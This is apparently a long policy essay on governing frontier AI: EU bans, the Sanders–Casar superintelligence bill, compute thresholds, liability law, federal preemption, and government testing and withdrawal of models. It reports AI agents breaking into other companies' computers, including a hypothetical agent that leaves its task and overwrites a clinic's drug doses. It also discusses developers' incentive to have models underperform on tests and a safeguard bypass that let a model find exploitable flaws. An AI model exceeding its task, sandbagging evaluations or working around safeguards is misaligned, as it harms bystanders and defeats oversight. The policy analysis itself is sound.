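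On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply another ban, on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July.

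An app sold as a way to undress people in photos is easy to identify, but a general image model that can make the same pictures is harder to identify because its developer built it for something else. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, although people may then produce them anywhere the model is available. A drafter can limit a ban to apps built or sold for the purpose, which makes breaches easy to prove but does not cover general models. The drafter can instead require every image model to block such pictures, but a regulator must then inspect the models to judge how well the blocks will hold against requests that nobody has tried.

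### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, bans AI systems based on what they can do. Their summary of the same name, released on 3 September, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

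The full text followed on 23 September and appears to set a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text's first definition as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill forbids any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans,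 and to modify the system's own functions.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Without the rule on internal use, a developer could keep a banned model for its own staff. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for reckless or deliberate violations, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

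The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines by the computing power used to train it. Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Someone has to hold a banned system during this work, so a ban on possession needs an exemption for the work. Removal would also be hard to verify, because unlearning methods often only hide information that remains in the model.

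### Applying the definition to a model on sale

OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day the sponsors announced their bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI generally means AI that equals human reasoning, while "superintelligence" generally means AI that surpasses it. But the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match" human performance, so its wording would ban AGI too. Suppose this definition were law and prosecutors charged OpenAI's managers with breaking it.

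The court would have to decide which human to compare with Astra. Astra's results on competition mathematics put it far ahead of most adults in that subject, but the definition doesn't specify how skilled the human must be. A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, with 20 each in mathematics, programming and writing, and 10 each in running long projects, teaching, negotiating and interpreting video. The model wins a task if it does better than the human, and wins a domain if it wins more than half of the tasks in it. The results below are invented.

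| Human in the comparison | Tasks won (of 100) | Domains won (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 82 | 6 |
| Professional in the field | 56 | 3 |
| Best specialist in the field | 21 | 1 |

The model is clearly illegal if the court compares it with an ordinary adult, and probably legal if the comparison is with the best specialists. It beats professionals at most tasks but in fewer than half of the domains. Under the later wording, "most domains or tasks", the prosecution could argue that a majority of either is enough. The verdict would then depend on who compiled the test. If the defence persuaded the court to add 20 negotiation tasks that the model fails, the model's score would drop from 56 out of 100 to 56 out of 120, which is less than half.

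The court would also have to decide the test conditions. A model may fail on its first attempt but succeed within a hundred, or fail on its own but succeed once it can search the web and run code. The summary's phrase about easy modification makes this harder. Prosecutors could argue that a model that fails today would pass after another week of training, but the surest way to prove it would be to build that system, which the bill forbids.

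If a ban carries prison terms, prosecutors must prove violations beyond reasonable doubt, and the US Constitution requires the law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how risky it was. Defence lawyers would say that "could lead to" superintelligence requires a similar guess. Prosecutors could reply that the Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did, and that their case concerns an actual model.

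Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Brockman's remark about AGI could therefore become evidence that OpenAI's managers knew of such a risk. Developers who fear prosecution have a reason to say less about their models and perhaps to test them less, which would leave inspectors with less information.

A capability ban would also make developers want their models to do badly on tests, whereas a drug company wants its product to do well in trials and the regulator checks that the good results are real. Poor results are easy to produce and cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Under this bill, prosecutors could therefore convict a developer whose model had plainly shown a banned ability, but a regulator could not certify that any other powerful model was legal. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal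 naive about the complexities of benchmarking, although he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

Nobody can test the second definition directly, because that would mean letting a system try to disempower humanity. Experts would have to extrapolate from smaller trials, without a theory that connects those trials to a real attempt.

Prosecutors might not need either definition, since one precursor trait is enough. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release as saying that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. The defence could argue that a model that speeds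 up parts of the work has not automated the process. If the court rejected that argument, the bill would outlaw leading models that people already use.

Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, might attract Republican support. But the existing text mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so the drafters would have to start by writing a definition.

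Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It would still allow narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build anything stronger only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that it would stay under control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the court would not have to compare the system with humans. The wording acts as a ban until science makes that demonstration possible, but the authority could lift the ban without a new act of Congress.

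### Counting operations instead

Computing power is much easier to measure than capability. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a typical language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weight. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the limit of 10²⁵ that Stan reports for the Sanders–Casar pause. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

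A training run of 10²⁵ operations is hard to hide from the owner of the computers. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. An inspector can check purchase records, electricity bills and job logs without understanding the neural network.

Lawmakers have set different thresholds for training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶, as does S. 2938, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of the models it covers for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of US legislation.

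None of these numbers marks the point where models become dangerous. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit lets through increasingly capable models over time. Developers can also add ability after the main training run, for example by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The limit also treats a large model that only forecasts the weather the same as one that can break into computers. If a government lowers the limit to catch efficient dangerous models, it will also catch more harmless ones.

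The Sanders–Casar bill bases its temporary pause on the measurable number and its permanent ban on the disputed definitions. A crude measure does less damage in a short pause, because its mistakes end when the pause ends. But the most serious legal questions then concern the permanent ban, whose terms are the hardest to prove.

### Who would notice a breach

A penalty deters only if someone is likely to discover the offence. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks an EU fine of up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice. If one breach in five is discovered, the expected fine is at most €280 million, and a practice that earns more than that is still profitable. If four in five are discovered, the maximum expected fine rises to €1.12 billion with no change in the law.

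Schwab and colleagues examined how often prohibitions come with a way to detect violations in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between June and July 2026, five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, recorded each relevant provision from the original texts, and had outside experts check each jurisdiction's results. They classified prohibitions by whether they target a use, a capability or an outcome. An outcome prohibition bans a specified harm, whatever the system's design or purpose.

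Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 target uses, 24 target capabilities and 13 target outcomes. 56% contain nothing about who would notice a breach. Of the other 44%, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, 30% don't name a monitor, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, assign monitoring to someone else, such as the police in Taiwan.

The strictest bans have the least support for enforcement. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect violations. Schwab and colleagues explain that such bans usually appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans are more often part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

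About half of the use bans in the study are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. No prohibition in the study takes effect at a set capability threshold. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the capability to carry out cyberattacks. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Drafters of a capability ban therefore have few precedents to copy.

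The study describes what the texts require and cannot show how often they are enforced. It leaves out the United States, China and all military and national-security rules. It also uses deliberately chosen jurisdictions and counts each section of a law as one record, so the percentages describe this collection of texts, not the world's laws.

### The case for a ban, and Koonin's objections

Supporters of a ban accept an imprecise definition because they fear an irreversible disaster. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of the technology, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong"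 and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support is evidence that some people close to the work share the fear, but it doesn't make the definition more precise.

When its sponsors introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they were still pressing for it on 1 December, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed his own law to slow AI development.

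In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil propose a treaty under which governments would ban the development of AI above an agreed limit on computing power and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. The treaty would not need to define superintelligence. It would also address the objection that a country that stops alone will fall behind, provided that the other countries comply.

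Koonin doubts that anyone could check whether they did. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count stocks of uranium, but a model is a file that people can copy in seconds. He argues that training a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. By the formula above, such a model would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations if it learned from 15 trillion tokens, which is below both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ limits. The objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks in buildings whose owners know who rented them. It becomes stronger as smaller runs produce more capable models, because the treaty would have to lower its cap towards sizes that nobody can distinguish from other computing.

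Koonin also expects governments to break any agreement that burdens them heavily, as many have done with climate targets. Secretive societies could cheat while open ones visibly complied. Marcus similarly objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would guarantee that the United States fell behind. The bill's sponsors want Washington to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls against those that continue. Casar has also responded to people who oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international deal, saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address Koonin's concern about a foreign rival.

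Koonin's last objection is political. Giving up nuclear weapons takes away nothing that most people use, but giving up more capable AI means forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. He thinks doctors, farmers and software developers would eventually defeat any lasting restraint. Casar replies that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. If a court read the precursor traits broadly enough to cover today's leading models, people would lose tools they rely on, and not only the future benefits of systems that nobody has built yet.

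Koonin supports narrower international bans on weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear forces. These applications do great harm and have few legitimate uses, so governments might keep restricting them. He models the bans on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he considers better than nothing even though some members have violated it. A government could prove a breach by showing that someone built a system for one of these purposes. That would be harder to prove for a general model that can help design a nerve agent even though its developer never intended it to.

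### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a ban on software must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use such code to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that publishing a model deserves the same protection. But courts also allow the government to restrict code because of what it does when run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

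Model weights resemble the DVD program more than they resemble readable source code, because a programmer can learn a method by reading source code but would learn almost nothing by reading billions of weights. The argument for protection is stronger for a research paper that explains how to train a banned system.

The ban's choice of verbs therefore matters. Selling access to a model, or running it for customers, is mostly commercial conduct, which governments routinely regulate, while publishing weights is closer to speech. The Sanders–Casar bill also forbids possession, which could apply to a researcher who keeps a copy on a private computer and never runs it. A careful drafter would put sale, operation, publication and possession in separate clauses, so a court could strike down one and leave the others in force.

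## Permitting a system without conditions

A government that rejects a ban and cannot write a precise rule ends up permitting the system, with no licence, official test or duty specific to AI. Such unconditional permission is rare for frontier models. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York require the developers of these models to publish policies on catastrophic risk. But developers there can still release a model without official approval.

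### What general law still covers

Break-ins by AI agents into other companies' computers show how much ordinary law can do about a permitted system. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

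Suppose a software company tells an AI agent to speed up a booking program. The agent breaks into a clinic's server, copies 40,000 patient records and overwrites a table of drug doses. A nurse then gives a patient twice the right dose. The agent's developer studies the logs but cannot explain why the agent left its task.

Criminal law hardly applies to this case. The main US statute on computer crime punishes intentional access without authorisation, so prosecutors need a person who intended the break-in, and nobody at either company did. Fraud requires deliberate deception, so prosecutors could charge a salesman who promised that the agent could not leave its workspace while knowing that it had done so before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, could act against the same promise without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Those two cases don't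 depend on why the agent acted, but they would do little to help the patient.

The patient could sue for negligence, which means proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. US judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

c < r × L

where c is the cost of the precaution, r is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the harm, and L is the loss. If a monitor costs $2 million a year and a break-in causes a loss of $50 million, leaving the monitor out is careless if it would have cut the yearly chance of a break-in by more than four percentage points. The developer's expert can reply that nobody knows what a monitor would have caught, because nobody knows why the agent did it. The patient's lawyer will do better to attack a decision that anyone can judge without a theory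 of the model, such as giving the agent unlimited access to the internet.

Under product liability, the patient has to prove a defect but not carelessness. US courts disagree on whether software counts as a product, and in many states the patient must also show that a safer design was available. A new EU directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume one, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence. The less developed the science of inspection is, the stronger the defence, but it is harder to use once similar break-ins have been publicly reported. The clinic cannot claim under the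 directive, which compensates only individuals.

European data-protection law applies to the copied records whatever the agent's reasons were. The clinic would normally have to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it. Regulators could fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for keeping the copies without a lawful reason. The law would not apply if the agent had copied only the clinic's software.

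All these claims depend on whether the clinic can find out whose agent broke in. Without a duty to report incidents, the developer may be the only one who knows.

### Silence, postponement and override

A government can permit AI by never legislating. In June, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, noted in his column *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The lack of such a law doesn't mean that anyone has judged the systems safe, and any state legislature can still regulate them within its own borders.

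The EU's AI Act sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, but the EU has postponed them. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready.

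The delay will have effects after it ends, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. But companies at least know what the duties are and when they start, which they would not know if the law did not address these systems.

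A legislature can also forbid others to regulate, which makes permission harder to withdraw. Republicans have repeatedly tried to have Congress override, or "preempt", state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described one attempt, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a later plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The White House has also acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces those moves and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group.

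| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill | The Senate removes it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans propose new wording to block enforcement of state AI laws | Congress does not adopt it |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling on the federal theory |
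| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft with a three-year override | No statute; Trahan now wants stronger state laws to survive |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC proposes a policy statement that federal rules displace conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly legislating on AI, which the president had warned them against six months earlier. But federal pressure had some effect even without a federal statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new version, which relies on notices to the public, drops many important safety and testing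 requirements. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes it less likely that Congress will simply override state laws.

The wording of an override also determines whether victims can sue, because negligence and product liability in the United States are mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal medical device law barred most state injury claims over a device that federal regulators had approved. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, so the injured patient could still sue. An override without such a clause might remove the state's AI rules and also the claims that victims can bring where no such rules exist.

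### Requests that work like rules

Officials who cannot set conditions can still ask developers to accept them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, does the testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The government learns from these tests, but the centre cannot block a release.

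On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. Officials cited security concerns, and a source said the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

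OpenAI complied the next day. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model.

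More government testing followed, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, under which testing is voluntary.

Accounts also differ on who chose the early customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to approve them first, but OpenAI said only, in its announcement, that it had told the government about their participation. If officials made no decision, OpenAI had nothing to appeal against. Officials did not publish what the extra tests found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model any safer.

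Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. OpenAI could have faced a similar order if it had refused the request, so its agreement was only partly voluntary.

The administration then drew up a framework for voluntary testing, under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. It finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

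Informal requests can also reduce inspection. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI early access to new models, and dropped the request only in October. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the US testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. No statute protects the testers from such pressure.

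### Regulating too early or too late

Early rules often target the wrong technology. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping. It required digital audio recorders to limit repeated copying. Personal computers soon became the usual way to copy music, and the Act's definition of a recorder did not cover them. A law that set conditions for AI chatbots in 2023 could likewise have failed to cover agents.

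Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A required test that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Exempting small developers would reduce this burden, but it would also let a small developer with a dangerous model avoid the test.

Permission doesn't reliably avoid either problem. Only five developers had announced testing agreements with the US government by May 2026, and a start-up is less likely than OpenAI to get a meeting with the commerce secretary. Froman argues that without a legislative framework, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly or incompetently once it is alarmed. The events of June support them. The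 government had no legal way to require two weeks of testing before a model's release, so it used a measure designed for exports to take two models off the market and held back a third by request.

That supports a modest legal power to test and delay, but not detailed rules about how models must behave. An official can accept the lesson of the 1992 Act and still want the power to test and delay enacted before the next alarm.

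### Preparing for harm

A government that permits systems it cannot inspect can still reduce the damage they do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. The clinic in the example would be more resilient if it kept an offline copy of its dose table and had a pharmacist check unusual doses.

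They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even if some models are unsafe or fall into the wrong hands. In their view, people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which limits how fast AI transforms society. Two of them earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that safety concerns already slow the spread of AI in high-stakes fields. They also warn against protecting existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

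If better preparation cut the possible loss in the earlier example from $300 billion to $100 billion, the break-even risk would rise from 3.2% to about 9.1%. At a risk of 5%, permitting the system would then bring an average gain of $4.5 billion instead of a loss. Such preparation also helps against foreign systems and copied weights, which a domestic ban or shutdown order may not reach.

The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on organisations adopting AI. The clinic never bought the agent that broke into its server, so its caution about new technology gave it no extra time. Resilience also does little against irreparable losses.

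Resilience can also decline while a government waits. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can guard against the risks. A power company that replaces its control-room staff with AI loses the people who could run the grid without it. An official who relies on resilience therefore has to fund and test it, since permission alone won't produce it.

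### Signs that permission is failing

The most direct sign is a rising rate of harm. If use of AI agents doubles in a year while break-ins rise from 3 to 12, each task has become twice as risky. But developers who have no duty to report need not disclose either number, so an official may have to rely on less direct signs:

- The same accident recurs after developers have had time to prevent it. In September CBS News described a newly disclosed Anthropic hacking incident as the fourth of its kind.
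- Officials learn about serious incidents from journalists or victims, months after the developer knew.
- Injured people lose in court because they cannot explain what the system did, or insurers stop covering harm from AI.
- Developers give testers less time or less access than before, and nobody can make them do otherwise.
- Officials keep asking companies to hold back releases. A single request may be a response to an emergency, but by the third the government is running a licensing system without published criteria or a right of appeal.
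- Hospitals, banks or power companies fail a drill in which they have to work for a day without AI. Stopping a dangerous system would then cause serious harm of its own, and the cost of a stop will keep growing for as long as the government waits.

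## Acting by executive order or under existing emergency law

If U.S. officials conclude during an emergency that permitting uninspectable AI systems has failed, they cannot wait for Congress to pass a law. The government can act faster through an executive order, which is a president's written direction to federal agencies, or through emergency powers that existing statutes give those agencies. Either can take effect within hours, but only within the limits that Congress and the Constitution impose.

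The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court held that such an order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and the owners got their mills back. A president can tell agencies what to buy, what to study and how to use the powers they have, but he can't stop a private company from selling an AI model unless a statute lets some agency forbid it.

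A president also cannot bind his successor. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had lasted less than 15 months, less time than many companies need to plan and build a data centre.

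Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework that the administration finished in August. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government early access to such a model. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also provides no new money and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

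Section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give agencies. The order therefore did not authorise a compulsory stop, but it left in place any power to stop a model that the Commerce Department might already have under export law. The department claimed to have such a power ten days later.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), it was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, under a programme run with the government.

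Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then tested Fable. Gizmodo reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other federal officials about research in which the model had found flaws in Amazon's security software.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

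The letter restricted access by nationality, so on paper every American could go on using both models. But a developer that knows a user's location and credit card still doesn't know the user's nationality. Many people also use a model indirectly. An American company may send prompts from staff in ten countries through a single account, or build the model into a sales tool or an autonomous agent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned customers that the restriction could cover all of these kinds of access.

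Even a check that wrongly admitted only one foreign user in a thousand would not have been enough, because it would have let in 100,000 out of 100 million. The export statute allows a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a single wilful violation. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including its own foreign employees, and left its other models running.

Export law let Lutnick control who received the model, but he was apparently worried about what any user could make it do. An American criminal can use a safeguard bypass as easily as a foreign one. His order addressed American misuse only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from its foreign ones, and so withdrew the model from everyone. If Anthropic had been able to separate them, the bypass would have stayed open to every American customer.

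### Two accounts of the bypass

The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the fullest version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed how to bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly and as a last resort.

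The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarises press reports that the bypass let the model find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If so, anyone who learned the bypass had something close to Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. Amazon's warning also deserves some weight because Amazon supplies Anthropic with money and computing power and so stood to lose from a withdrawal, although it also sells its own AI models.

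Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had offered it only spoken evidence of one bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

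Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal bypass. The company had warned at launch that narrow ones would exist, because it suspects no developer can yet prevent them. It planned to keep bypasses narrow or hard to find, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model.

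Testers could check part of this dispute in a day by giving GPT-5.5 the same code and comparing the results. Establishing how widely the bypass worked is harder. People who defend computer systems routinely ask for flaws to be found and fixed, and the resulting list of flaws is just as useful to an attacker. One demonstration shows that a filter can fail, but not how many other requests would get through or whether a skilled attacker could use the same trick on a bank's software. Nobody could inspect the model well enough to answer those questions on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing suggest that a universal bypass was hard to find, but they don't rule one out.

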